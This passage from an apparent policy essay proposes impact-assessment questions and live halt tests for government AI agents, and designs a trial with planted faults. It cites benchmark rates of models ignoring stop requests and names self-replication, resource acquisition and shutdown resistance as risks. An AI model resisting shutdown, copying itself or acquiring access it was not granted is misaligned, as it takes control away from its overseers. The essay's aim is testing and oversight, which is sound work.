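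The team could answer the better question like this: "The agent can start sub-agents but can't create machines. We asked it to start eleven sub-agents, and the control service blocked the last one. On 12 September we expected to find the main agent and ten sub-agents running. We found those and one more, left over from a trial in July, which we shut down. The supplier has not told us whether it has tested the model for unprompted copying."

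The last sentence is an "unknown", so it counts as the riskiest answer. Since the agent can't create machines or connect to an unapproved server, the official might still approve it and require a weekly comparison of running agents with the list. She should also have the department request the test results before it renews the contract. If the agent could create machines and reach any website, as the original settings allowed, the same unknown would be a good reason to refuse.

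The template should ask about stopping the agent in the most detail, because a department can easily believe that it has the answer. A reply such as "Yes. Officers can use the stop button at any time, and we have documented the procedure" would be poor because it could be true even if nobody had ever tried to stop the agent.

A good reply would report a test: "On 14 September a security engineer from outside the project stopped the agent while it and ten sub-agents were sorting 200 test applications. The main agent and nine sub-agents ended within 20 seconds. The cloud account restarted the tenth, which ran for another 11 minutes. We turned off automatic restart for these jobs. On 16 September the engineer repeated the test, and all eleven ended within 25 seconds. The database rejected their credentials after 40 seconds. The engineer also tried to disable the stop mechanism with the agent's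 credentials and could not."

Suppose the department had set a one-minute limit for fully stopping the agent, including its credentials. The first test fails, so the official must refuse deployment. After the second test she can approve it, with another test every three months and whenever the agent gets a new tool. The report of the failure makes the answer more believable because it describes a fault that the team had to find and fix. The official should want to see such failures, and people would be less willing to report them if she held every failed first test against the team.

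### Objections

**Longer forms may get worse answers.** This is a serious worry, and the repeated paragraph in the Employment Insurance assessment looks like the work of a tired author. Teams assessing most systems would answer only the screening question, but those assessing agents would face a longer form than they do now. The Treasury Board Secretariat could make room by dropping yes-or-no questions that the new ones replace, such as whether a process exists for revoking access. Johnson and Heidari didn't vary the length of their templates, so it remains an open question whether people answer longer forms less carefully.

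**Teams can stage the evidence.** A team might run the halt test when the agent has little work and only two sub-agents, or repeat the test until it passes and attach only the last result. Requiring a log of every attempt makes selective reporting riskier, and a reviewer can choose when to run the test and how much work the agent has at the time. Neither safeguard is foolproof, because the project team controls much of the information. Even a staged test is better evidence than a ticked box, because it shows that the stop has worked once.

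An assessment can be published and still be a checkbox exercise. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries in the Canadian government's public register of AI systems and found that they favour technical description and leave out much of the human judgment, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run the systems. They warn that such disclosure can become "a performative compliance exercise". The register is separate from the impact assessments, but even a well-written account of a halt test could become performative if nobody outside the department was able to question it.

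**A deployer's test may miss rare behaviour.** Suppose an agent ignores 0.8% of stop requests, the overall rate on one of the benchmarks in *ShutdownMod*. If the department makes 20 independent requests, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. It would need about 373 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 11.7%, the highest that Qwen 3.8 27B showed when it could verify requests, a 20-request test would miss the problem only about 8% of the time.

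A small office should therefore not conclude from a few successful tests that the model always obeys. The provider should test that, because it can run thousands of trials. The department's test is much better at finding faults in its own set-up. An automatic restart or a forgotten credential tends to cause the same failure every time, so one or two realistic tests may reveal it. For the rare case where the model refuses, the department relies on its external stop.

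A form can't replace technical limits, but it is useful to the extent that it makes people test them. Limits can be missing, too high or broken without anybody noticing, as with the leftover access to supplier records in the worked example.

### A trial

A trial could compare the old and new questions by having separate teams use different templates to assess several simulated systems, some with planted faults. Johnson and Heidari's classroom study would be a good starting point, with three changes. The participants would be working officials instead of students. They would have access to account settings, logs and a running system, because many of the students complained that a one-paragraph description left them guessing. Most importantly, the organisers would count the faults each team found, whereas the classroom study recorded the concerns students wrote down.

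The systems might look like this:

| System | Planted fault | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grants agent A | A credential carries administrator rights that the project file doesn't mention | Resource acquisition |
| Grants agent B | The agent can install its own software on a spare server | Self-replication |
| Grants agent C | The cloud account restarts sub-agents after a halt | Shutdown resistance |
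| Grants agent D | None | False alarms |
| Scoring software without agent powers | It ranks rural businesses too low | Whether the new questions crowd out work on bias |

The organisers would randomly assign teams to one of three templates. The first group would use the existing questionnaire, and the second would use it with the new questions added. The third would use the existing questionnaire with an extra blank page headed "What else could go wrong?" and would get the same additional time as the second group. Without the third group, the organisers couldn't tell whether the new questions had helped or the teams had just spent longer looking.

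Every team would finish with a one-page list of the problems it found and its decision on deployment, in a common format so that graders could mark it without knowing which template the team had used. The graders would record the faults found, false alarms, hours spent, and whether the team refused to deploy the agent or fixed the fault first. The last measure matters because a team could notice the restart setting, write it down and launch the agent anyway.

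The number of teams depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose that 20% of teams find a given fault with the old template and they hope for 50% with the new one. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a standard approximation gives the number of teams per group:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 36

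That comes to at least 108 teams across the three groups if each team assesses one faulty agent, which would be expensive. Having each team assess several systems would reduce the number of teams, but not proportionally, because a good team will tend to do well on all of them. A smaller pilot could still show which questions are confusing and how long the tests take before anyone pays for the full trial.

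The people who plant the faults should not be the ones who wrote the new questions, or the questions will fit the faults too neatly. They should include a few faults that no question mentions, to test whether the longer form makes teams less alert to problems it doesn't cover. Officials in a trial know they are being watched and have no launch date to meet, so a second stage would follow real departments for about a year. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, but researchers could count how often the assessment led a department to remove a permission, lower a limit or delay a launch.

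A new template might make teams write more about shutdown without making them find the restart fault any more often. A government that got this result should drop the questions and spend the money on engineers who can run the halt test.
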